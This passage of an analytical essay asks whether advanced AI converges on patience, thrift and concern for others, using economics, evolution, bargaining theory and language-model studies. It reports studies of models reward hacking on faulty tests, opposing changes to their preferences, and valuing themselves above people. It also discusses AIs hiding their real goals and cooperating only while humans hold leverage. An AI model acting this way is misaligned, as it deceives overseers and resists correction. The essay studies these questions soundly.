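30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all, so a mind has to ignore nearly everything, and its values tell it what deserves attention. A system that judged every step only by its effect on paperclip production would have to consider endless obstacles. It might replace wood with metal to defeat termites, and would then have to deal with rust.

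Having many values also prevents extremes, because each can limit the others. A hungry person on a diet eats freely, then remembers the diet once the hunger has passed. Heylighen considers this inconsistency a strength because it lets people adapt to situations nobody could have predicted. A superintelligence would therefore have no reason to get rid of it.

A mind can have a single goal even when there are too many possibilities to check them all. Chess programs face the same 10⁸⁸ lines of play and still beat every human player. They learn which positions look promising, and these judgments direct their attention much as Heylighen's values do, but the judgments all serve the goal of winning. Heylighen would answer that chess is a narrow world and that shortcuts from one field rarely work in another. Even so, a mind in a wider world might need only more instrumental values, not more final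 ones.

The argument is stronger for language models, because they learn from human writing, which is full of human values. Heylighen predicts that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it has read makes that a sensible next step. This may well be right for an ordinary request. But the model would have learned its restraint from people, and it isn't clear that it would keep that restraint if developers later trained it hard on a single measure of output.

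Plural values needn't include concern for others either. Humans have the variety of values Heylighen wants, and they have still cleared a great deal of forest. He says evolution promotes selfishness, and he expects AI to be safer because it hasn't evolved under the same pressure. He thinks AI takes its goals from its users and tends to please them too much. If so, an AI is less likely to turn on humanity of its own accord, but it is also less likely than Gawdat hopes to tell a general that a war is stupid.

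### Would people like the answer?

If moral reasoning did motivate a superintelligence, its behavior would depend on which moral theory it found convincing. Häggström cites a possibility from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The AI would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. The efficiency drive leads to the same outcome when the final goal is pleasure. Human brains are very unlikely to be the most efficient arrangement, so the AI would take them apart.

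Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligence might decide that human extinction was for the best. They think there are some arguments for that view, though acting on it might not harm anyone. Dung says that if our extinction were morally good, we probably should not resist it. Few people would find these positions reassuring, and supporters of the hypothesis mean something very different by flourishing.

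Less exotic theories also differ on what flourishing is. Gawdat admires the way tigers eat the weakest deer and fertilize the trees. If flourishing means living as one's species evolved to live, an AI should leave the tigers alone. If it means a life with little suffering, the AI might feed the tigers something else, or let them die out. If it means getting what one wants, the AI would have to weigh the wishes of the deer, the tigers, and people who like knowing there are tigers in the forest.

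Bostrom suggested a compromise for the hedonist case, in which humanity would keep the Milky Way and almost all of the accessible universe would become hedonium. With a hundred billion other galaxies, this would give up only about a hundred-billionth of the possible pleasure. A strict hedonistic utilitarian would still refuse, because a galaxy of hedonium contains more pleasure than a galaxy of people. The AI would accept the compromise only if it cared about something besides pleasure, or if its designers had made sure it would.

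## Does competition reward patience or haste?

The convergence hypothesis could come true through selection, even if moral argument never persuades a superintelligence to value the long run or other life. Suppose many self-improving systems start out with very different goals. If some kinds prosper and others disappear, the survivors may have similar goals even though none of them changed its own.

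### How the patient end up with the capital

Ramsey, who refused to discount later enjoyments, conjectured in his 1928 paper that if families discounted at different rates, the most patient would reach Bliss and everyone else would live at subsistence level. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for an economy in which households can't borrow against their future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

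A household with discount factor β adds to its capital when

β(1 + r) > 1

where *r* is the yearly return. Suppose the return is 4%. A household with a discount factor of 0.98 saves, because 0.98 × 1.04 is about 1.02. A household with a discount factor of 0.95 gets 0.99, so it spends some of its capital every year. As the patient household's savings build up, the return falls, because the best investments come first. The patient household stops adding to its capital when the return reaches about 2%. The other would save only at returns above 5.3%, so it eventually has nothing left.

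Differences in growth rates compound over time. Capital that grows at 4% a year is about 50 times larger after a century, while capital that grows at 1% is 2.7 times larger. If the two start equal, the first ends up about 19 times as large as the second. Even if the savers earning 4% started with only 1% of all capital, they would own 16% of it after one century and 78% after two.

Patience isn't the only thing that matters in a market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies in which nobody can gain except at someone else's expense, which is the result when people can trade insurance against every possible event. They proved that whether a trader survives in such an economy depends entirely on discount factors and beliefs. In the simplest case, the trader who survives is the one with the highest value of

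ln β − D

where *D* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Suppose traders bet every year on a fair coin. One has a discount factor of 0.95 and knows the coin is fair, which gives a score of −0.051. Another has a discount factor of 0.96 but thinks heads will come up 60% of the time, and scores −0.061. The second trader is more patient and still loses everything in the long run. With a discount factor of 0.98, the same trader would score −0.041 and win in spite of the false belief.

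This result supports one part of the convergence hypothesis, because it predicts that the systems left in the market will be far-sighted and well informed. But the formula doesn't include what a trader wants to buy. A system that saves to make paperclips has the same prospects as an equally patient and well-informed system that saves to plant forests. The result also doesn't support the claim that such systems consume less, because the most patient household ends up with everything.

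The conclusion is less firm outside these models. Blume and Easley show that it can fail when markets are incomplete, and that traders' preferences can then affect who survives. In Bouché and Pakhnin's model (*Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, 2025), less patient households can keep some capital when people keep entering the economy with none. Public debt or a tax on wages can also make this possible. If developers kept releasing new AI systems, the most patient systems might never own all the capital. For now, companies own the capital that AI systems use, so this kind of selection would act first on the companies.

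All these models assume that property is secure. If thieves took about 3% of the patient household's capital each year and left the other household alone, the growth rates of 4% and 1% would become almost equal. If they took more, the patient household would fall behind.

### Racing for open territory

Nobody owns most of the universe, so there is no property to protect until someone arrives. Even so, some astronomers have expected selection among civilizations to favor the gentle ones. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive the limits to it, and that the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that warlike societies would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could colonize much of the galaxy.

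*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) quotes both arguments and offers a less comforting model. Colonists send "seeds" to "oases", such as stars, where each successful seed grows a colony that sends out more seeds. The first seed to land on an empty oasis gets it, because it is hard to enforce a claim against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies have different values and make their own decisions. Eventually, the frontier consists of the descendants of the colonists who kept moving fastest.

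Suppose a frontier colony can launch three million seeds, and one in a million survives the journey. The colony can expect three successors. A colony that launched earlier, with only enough resources for a million seeds, could still expect one successor, which would be further ahead. Selection therefore favors earlier launches until each frontier colony averages only one successor. By then, almost everything a frontier colony gathers goes into seeds that die on the way.

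Hanson also works out how many resources these colonists would spend on sturdier seeds. If the risk of destruction is constant over the journey, halving it raises the survival rate from one in a trillion to one in a million. A colony should be willing to spend up to a million times as much on each seed to achieve this.

Hanson compares the colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. They pass over resources that take a long time to exploit, because stopping for them would mean falling behind. Some forests might survive this way too, but only if they happened to grow where the colonists had no reason to make even a quick stop.

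These colonists are hasty, but they plan far ahead. Hanson proves that once the expansion has settled into a steady wave, they have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with it. They would give full weight to a benefit ten thousand years away if it arrived at the frontier, and less weight if it arrived further behind. So competition could produce agents that plan for thousands of generations and still use up every oasis as fast as they can. These agents would fit the claim that self-improving systems take a long view, but their long view wouldn't help anything living on the oases.

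The model assumes that no authority can restrain the colonists. Hanson acknowledges that it leaves out property rights and other forms of coordination between colonies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that whether the colonists are rapacious or careful will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A single system that controlled expansion from the start would have no rivals, so it could expand slowly, although the model includes no reason for it to prefer that.

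This is also a problem for Sagan and Newman's argument. Their filter removes societies whose members have terrible weapons and can't live together. A superintelligence without rivals would pass the filter even if it cared about no one else.

Hanson's race doesn't necessarily eliminate colonists who care about flourishing. They could travel as fast as everyone else and turn to flourishing only once there were no empty oases left to reach. The instructions for this would take up very little of a seed's memory. Even if the extra weight slowed the seeds by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after traveling ten billion light-years. This strategy works only if the colonists' goals survive an enormous number of copies and nobody can take the oases from them once they slow down. If it does work, the race favors colonists who expand quickly, whatever their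 final goals are.

### Cells that eat too fast

Yeast cells compete in a similar way for sugar, which they use to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. Baker's yeast often ferments sugar even when it could respire, which uses oxygen. According to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*, it gets about 32 molecules of ATP from each molecule of sugar by respiration and only 2 by fermentation.

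*Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* (Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer, 2001) explains how wasting sugar can benefit a cell. A cell generally can't both make ATP quickly and get a lot of it from each molecule of sugar. When cells share their sugar, a fast, wasteful cell can have the advantage because any sugar an efficient cell saves is available to its competitors.

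Suppose a fermenting cell and a respiring cell share 105 molecules of sugar, and the fermenting cell eats 20 times as fast. It eats 100 molecules and makes 200 ATP, while the respiring cell eats 5 and makes 160. If both had respired, they would have made 1,680 each. The fermenting cell has harmed itself too, but it still outgrows its neighbor. Among a thousand respiring cells, it would make more ATP by fermenting than by respiring, since nearly all the loss would fall on the others.

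If each cell is in its own droplet with 105 molecules of sugar, the respiring cell makes 3,360 ATP and the fermenting cell makes 210, so the respiring cell can leave 16 times as many offspring. Pfeiffer and colleagues find that efficient use of sugar may evolve where the environment is spatially divided, because cells and their offspring then keep more of what they save. According to *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield*, selection favors fast growth in well-mixed environments rich in nutrients, but in isolated niches with little food it favors the number of offspring a cell can produce from its supply.

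Part of the trade-off comes from physics. *The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield* explains that a chemical reaction that wasted no energy would run at a rate of zero, just as an ideal engine delivers no power. The success of fast eaters also fits the maximum power principle.

But the wasteful cells use protein efficiently. A cell can devote only a limited part of its protein to making ATP, and Nilsson and Nielsen (2016), in *Metabolic Trade-offs in Yeast are Caused by F1F0-ATP synthase*, calculate that fermentation makes more ATP per gram of protein than respiration does. Fermentation is therefore efficient when sugar is plentiful and protein is scarce.

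Fast competitors don't always win, and even when they do well, they don't always drive out thrifty ones. *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* describes work on yeast in which fast and thrifty strains can coexist if conditions change with the seasons. It adds that researchers haven't found the trade-off between speed and thrift in every case.

For both the cells and Ramsey's households, thrift wins when those who save a resource get to keep it. Self-improving systems that all drew on one power supply, without paying for what they used, would be like cells sharing a drop of sugar water. A system that halved its electricity use would leave more for its rivals. If each system had its own supply, or paid for every unit, the thrifty ones would have the advantage. The rules for sharing resources could therefore matter as much as how intelligent the systems are. Researchers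 have begun to test language models on such problems.

### Is war always a waste?

Competitors can also fight over resources, and Gawdat's argument about waste is strongest here. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) uses a similar idea to ask why rational states ever go to war when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses.

Suppose two sides want a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each of them, so both would do better with any split that gives each side between 40 and 60. More generally, if side A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*_A and *c*_B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share, *x*, satisfies

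p − c_A < x < p + c_B

If both sides lose something by fighting and neither likes gambling, a divisible prize can always be split in a way that both prefer to war. Fearon thinks few leaders have liked gambling with their countries, but an AI's goal could lead it to prefer gambling. If a system needed at least 80% of the prize to achieve anything, an even split would be worthless to it, and it would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything.

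Fearon gives two main reasons why rational sides might still fail to reach a bargain. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both expect to win 80% of the time, each thinks war is worth 70, and no split of 100 gives both of them that much. They could correct the mistake by telling each other what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can simply believe the other.

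The other reason is that a side may have no way to commit to a bargain. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 65 − 10 = 55 to either side, and no split gives both sides more than 55. Both would be better off with 50 each and no war, but neither could trust the other not to attack.

A shift in power can cause the same problem even when there is no advantage in striking first. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war keeps it for the remaining years. The two sides are equally strong now, but from next year A would win 90% of the time. If B fights now, it can expect 500, minus the 10 it loses by fighting, which leaves 490. If B waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Over the other nine years, A has to give B only what B could expect from fighting then, which is 90 − 10 = 80. Waiting therefore gives B at most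 180, so it attacks, although both sides would prefer to share the prize equally for ten years. A would gladly promise to share it, but next year A would gain by breaking the promise.

Fearon also considers prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing. One side could pay the other, or they could take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem too, because two princes could draw lots for a throne but the loser might fight anyway.

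### Could AIs make better bargains?

Gawdat expects rival AIs to avoid war by talking to each other quickly, but slow communication isn't one of Fearon's reasons for war. The AIs would have to be able to believe each other, and each would need a reason to keep its word after the balance of power changed.

Self-improvement could make the commitment problem worse, because a system that is about to become much stronger is in A's position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons to countries racing to build superintelligence. It concludes that both, especially the commitment problem, raise the risk of war before any country succeeds. AIs that represented those countries would face the same problem even if they disliked waste.

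AIs might have better tools for reaching peaceful agreements. In a 2008 talk published alongside *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro 2009), Omohundro suggested that AIs could show each other their source code. Two programs might each contain the rule "keep the peace if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise attack". Each could read the other's code, confirm that they match, and keep the peace without relying on a promise. He also suggested that the two sides could build a third system together, inspect it and let it carry out the agreement.

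It is hard for each side to verify that the code it is shown is the code the other system actually runs. Omohundro points out that the best secret strategy would be to convince the other side that it has seen your real utility function while you hide the real one elsewhere. Even an honest system might be hard to read, because a neural network consists of billions of numbers, and its own developers can't reliably tell from them what it will do. A self-improving system might also rewrite itself after the inspection, so the agreement would have to cover its future versions.

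An older way to make communication believable is to send a signal that wastes resources, because an effortless signal would be easy to fake. Omohundro gives the example of gazelles that leap into the air when they see a cheetah. The leap uses energy and time that a weak gazelle couldn't spare, so the cheetah takes it as good evidence that a chase would fail and looks for another target, which saves both animals a useless chase.

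Rivalry could even reverse the efficiency drive. Omohundro expects a system on its own to become compact and energy-efficient, but a system with rivals would have a reason to make itself so complicated that they had to waste resources observing and predicting it. He calls the result "Mutually Assured Distraction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, and thinks the waste would give both sides a reason to seek peace. This is a fair point in favor of the hypothesis, although people have had the same reason to avoid war and have still fought.

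### Those who can't fight back

A bargain protects the weaker side only if fighting would bring the stronger side some risk or loss. Suppose a superintelligence has a 99% chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100, and would lose 1 by fighting. War is worth 98 to it on average, so it would reject any deal that left the other side more than 2. If it were certain to win without losses, it would have no reason to leave the other side anything. War would still be bad for the weaker side, but peace might require handing over everything.

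In the 2007 talk, Omohundro described "energy encryption", a way for a weak system to make conquest unrewarding. The weak system collects free energy, for instance from starlight, and scrambles it so that nobody can use it without a key. If a stronger system takes over, the weak system throws away the key. Suppose the weak system has 100 units of energy and conquering it would take 10. Scrambling turns the stronger system's gain of 90 units into a loss of 10, so the stronger system would do better to trade for even a few units.

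Omohundro argues that some weaker systems could coexist with stronger ones because certain problems are easier to pose than to solve, assuming that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture. This deals with the greatest weakness in the argument that war is wasteful, because it gives the strong a reason to leave the weak alone. But it depends on scrambling being much easier than unscrambling. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that some problems are hard in the worst case. A weak system would still have to choose a scrambling method that a much cleverer opponent couldn't undo.

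The stronger system might also want something harder to scramble, such as matter or space. A forest can't encrypt its sunlight or throw away a key, so this defense doesn't protect it. Someone powerful would have to bargain on its behalf, and its safety would then depend on what that party wants.

People have leverage over AI systems at present because they run the power stations and chip factories. But an AI that cooperated only for that reason would be like Bostrom's agent that calculates pi. It would stop cooperating once people lost that leverage, and if it were patient, it could wait decades for that to happen.

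### Does selection favor concern for others?

Omohundro takes a more hopeful view of the long run. Life has repeatedly moved to larger units of cooperation, as cells joined into organisms and organisms into hives and tribes. Cooperation often makes better use of resources, so cooperative groups can outcompete others. Members can still gain by cheating, as cancer cells do when they multiply at the body's expense, and every such group has needed ways to stop it.

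This history supports the idea that successful AIs will cooperate with useful partners, but it doesn't show that they will be kind to anyone else. For example, a tiger's cells cooperate extremely well with one another, which enables the tiger to kill deer.

Concern for others can also put a system at a disadvantage in markets where patient systems win. Suppose two equally patient systems earn 5% a year on their capital and spend 1% of it on their own operation. One spends another 1% on protecting forests, so its capital grows at 3% a year while the other's grows at 4%. The system that ignores forests has 2.6 times as much capital after a century and about 125 times as much after five centuries.

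Protecting forests could help an AI system compete if customers preferred systems that did so, or if governments taxed those that didn't. People make most of the choices between AI systems today, and they could select for kindness if they could recognize it. But this selection would pass on the values of the people choosing, and it might favor a convincing imitation of kindness just as much.

Like the colonists who cared about flourishing, the system that protects forests could save first and spend later. It would then grow as fast as its rival and have far more to spend on forests after five centuries. But many of the forests it wanted to protect might be gone by then.

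## What do present AI systems show?

Language models have become far more capable within a few years, so if intelligence by itself led to patience, thrift and concern for others, they might already show some sign of it. Researchers have had models choose between money now and money later, manage simulated fisheries, and play games that reward selfishness. Nearly all of this work compares different models, so it can show which traits go with capability but not how a system would change itself.

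### Do more capable models want the same things?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found the pattern that looks most like convergence. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers.

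More capable models answered more consistently. In the largest models, the chance of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A fell below 1%, so they would seldom waste resources by going in circles, as the man in Omohundro's Palo Alto example does. More capable models also had utility functions more similar to one another than weaker models did.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity between models comes from training on much the same text. More capable models could agree more because they have learned that text better, even if it is wrong. To find out whether capability itself makes models more alike, researchers would have to compare equally capable models trained on very different texts.

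The values were mixed. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. But more capable models generally chose against outcomes that would give an AI power through force, although a few capable ones did not. Models moderately favored outcomes that would give an AI power without force, and this preference neither rose nor fell with capability.

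The same models showed signs of instrumental reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. The more capable a model was, the more closely its preferences between starting points matched its preferences between the results they were likely to lead to. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models seem to have valued the starting points as means to those results.

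Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strong preferences would be reversed. The study does not show any model resisting such a change, but the trend fits goal preservation better than it fits Gawdat's expectation that a smarter system will see that it has the wrong objective and drop it.

### Are they more patient?

Mazeika and colleagues also had models choose between $1,000 now and another amount, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of one month to five years. They left out models whose answers formed no consistent pattern. Among the rest, hyperbolic discounting fitted the larger models' choices better than the smaller models', while exponential discounting fitted the larger models' choices worse. They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

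That conclusion doesn't follow from the shape of the curve alone, because a hyperbolic curve can be very steep. If an agent gives a reward *t* months away a weight of 1/(1 + t), a reward in five years counts for 1.6% of its full value. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.99 per month gives it 55%. The hyperbolic agent gives more weight than the exponential one only to rewards more than about 54 years away, far beyond any delay in the test. Hyperbolic discounting also makes agents abandon their own plans, so it would be odd for greater rationality to produce it.

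The models may be imitating people, who often discount future rewards this way. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes a model that had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller sum in one week. It chose the earlier payment even at 17 cents, turning down a return of nearly 18% for waiting three more weeks, and switched only when the earlier payment fell to 16 cents. When asked why, it described how people usually balance time and value, and mentioned hyperbolic discounting.

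Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured steepness directly, with a 27-question test that psychologists use on people. Under the usual formula, a reward *D* days away has a weight of

1/(1 + kD)

so it loses half its value after 1/*k* days. For people, *k* is about 0.013, and half the value is gone after 77 days. The language models had rates three to eight times lower, which puts the halfway point at roughly 8 to 20 months.

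The models were more patient than people, at least with imaginary money, but more thinking didn't reliably make them more patient. Writing out its reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) favor the present more, while it made one with 8 billion favor the future. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several with thinking turned on, had no orderly pattern of discounting.

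*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models released between May 2024 and November 2025 on choices between money now and more money later. Newer models were generally more consistent, and how patient a model appeared changed little across 36 wordings of the question. But a model can be consistently impatient, so this doesn't show that newer models are more patient.

Another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues distinguishes patience from the ability to judge whether a reward will arrive in time. They offered 30 models either $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the money that would come too late about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, such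 as GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got at least 95% right.

The more capable models were better at choosing the reward that suited a deadline someone else had set, which in this case was the smaller, earlier one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also change a model's own leaning towards short-term or long-term answers. They added a fixed pattern to the numbers inside Qwen3-4B as it ran, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Adding the reverse pattern pushed the model towards short-term answers.

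### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known experiment that looks for signs of restraint in how AI agents manage a shared resource. In one version, five agents running on the same model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses.

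If each agent catches 10 tons of fish a month, the stock always recovers, and after a year each has caught 120 tons. If they catch all the fish in the first month, each gets 20 tons. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean water but use the same mathematics.

Most models depleted the resource quickly, many in the first month. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full year in 53.3% of runs, compared with 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 6.7% for GPT-4. The more capable models used the resource more sparingly, which favors the hypothesis. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

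The reason seems to be foresight. Piatti and colleagues tested how often each model, acting alone, chose a catch that the lake could sustain. Scores on this test explained 92% of the differences in how long the resource lasted. When they added a reminder that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The reminder is based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the models the result of a calculation they often got wrong.

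As Piatti and colleagues point out, even a purely selfish agent has to leave some fish in the lake if it wants a large catch over the long run. GovSim therefore supports the claim that capable systems can plan for the long run. It can't show whether they care about the other agents, let alone the fish, which count only as future catches. A system that only wanted to make paperclips would preserve the fish stock just as well if it could sell fish to buy steel.

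Agents overused the resource 22% more when they couldn't talk to each other. Talking also gave some protection against a newcomer that the researchers had instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch, the others argued with it, and it took less afterward. Across all the runs, though, its arrival reduced GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%.

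*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents propose and vote on rules for their fishery, which the simulation then enforces. When there was enough for everyone, self-government raised the whole community's chance of survival by 22.5 percentage points. When the fishery could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared. Gawdat's argument about abundance would predict the first result. The scarce fishery is closer to the case of a forest standing on ore that a factory needs.

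### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

In GovSim, foresight and generosity mostly lead to the same catch. Economists use simpler games to distinguish them. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses one in which four players each start with 100 points and either keep them or put them into a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200. But each player gets back only 50 of the 100 points they put in, so a player who cares only about their own points does better by keeping them, whatever the others do.

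Li and Shirado ran this game 100 times with each of eight models and compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same company. These are the percentages of runs in which the model contributed:

| Models | Ordinary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

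When GPT-4o was made to reason in 15 steps before answering, it contributed 33% of the time. In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 did better than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. The yeast cells that ferment their sugar similarly do well at their group's expense.

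The instructions didn't state what the points were for. A model that reads "you are participating in a game" may reasonably infer that it should try to win as many points as it can, and a better reasoner will see how to do that. In one step-by-step trial, the steps GPT-4o wrote for itself ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest". So the result may reflect how models interpret a vague task more than what they value. It is still evidence against the idea that more thought alone will make a system generous.

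*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a more complex game. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. They could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier study. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and contributed five or fewer 69% of the time.

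More reasoning didn't always reduce contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high setting was run only once. In that run, the agents ended with 37 tokens each per round, fewer than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. Punishing someone uses up one token and destroys three of the target's, which probably accounts for many of the lost tokens and is the kind of waste Gawdat expects intelligence to avoid.

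### Newer models, and the last round

In later models, reasoning does not always reduce cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were similarly good at coordinating with a partner and thinking several moves ahead, but their share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

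Those two models didn't face the same opponents. The cheaper models played one another as well as simple programs with fixed strategies, while the leading models played only the programs, and only once in each combination. The trends among each company's cheaper models are firmer evidence. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with its GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with its Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies' models became more capable over this period. Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability did.

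Mazeika and colleagues found that models' *stated* preferences grew more alike as the models became more capable, but in Affonso's games only their skills converged. The result from the games is hard to reconcile with the convergence hypothesis, at least regarding concern for others.

In a ten-round game, the final round is especially informative because cooperating can no longer encourage the other player to cooperate later. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. It behaved like Bostrom's agent that is kind to people only while kindness helps it calculate pi. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but can't rule out that it doesn't reason backwards from the end of the game.

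By October 2026, the leading companies' models looked more alike in how often they cooperated. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 56.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54.4% for GPT-5.2 and 52.3% for Gemini 3. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning models need not be almost entirely selfish, as some of their predecessors were. On average, the three cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners but 18% of the time with partners who tried to exploit them.

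Reciprocity is sensible, and Omohundro would expect it from any system whose goal a partner could help achieve. It doesn't show how these models would treat someone who had nothing to offer. A better test would use a partner who can neither return a favor nor take revenge. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) is a step toward such a test. It notes that GovSim's agents all have equal rights to the resource, and introduces a simulation in which one agent may take everything that is left.

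### Passing the test instead of doing the job

The convergence hypothesis also predicts that capable systems will outgrow narrow aims. In programming, for example, an AI agent can try to write good software or merely to pass the tests that check it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in November 2026 with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code to fit the faulty test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated.

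The agents apparently took acceptance as permission. A single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Seeing the cheats also showed these agents how to cheat.

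Newer models didn't consistently cheat less. After seeing one accepted cheat, 86% of agents using GPT-4.1 cheated, compared with 96% for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it evidently understood the problem. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so no company's models reliably avoid cheating.

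Whether a habit like this passes from one AI to the next matters a great deal for self-improvement. Agents that had seen a cheat pass the tests cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. A new agent given only the first agent's written notes cheated 39% of the time, so most of the effect was gone. Training could pass the habit on more strongly than notes do, because a company that trained its next model on work the tests had accepted would also be training it on the cheats.

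Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbors, 30% were cheating after three rounds without warnings and 12% with them. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated. These results cover only one kind of fault in one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents also couldn't change their own goals, so the results can't show whether they would have chosen to keep this fault.

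### Why the evidence is weak either way

Most of these studies record what a model says it would choose. The money is hypothetical, and the model won't be in use five years later to spend it. Even the most capable models that Mazeika and colleagues tested picked the option to which they assigned the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time in open-ended answers. GPT-4o's choices also implied that it valued one country's people above another's, but it might deny this if asked directly.

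Small changes in the set-up can matter more than the model, so testing only one set-up can give a misleading picture of how cooperative a model is. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds an agent could see. In one game, the open model GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 1% of the time with the shortest history, 91% with a somewhat longer one and 2% with the longest.

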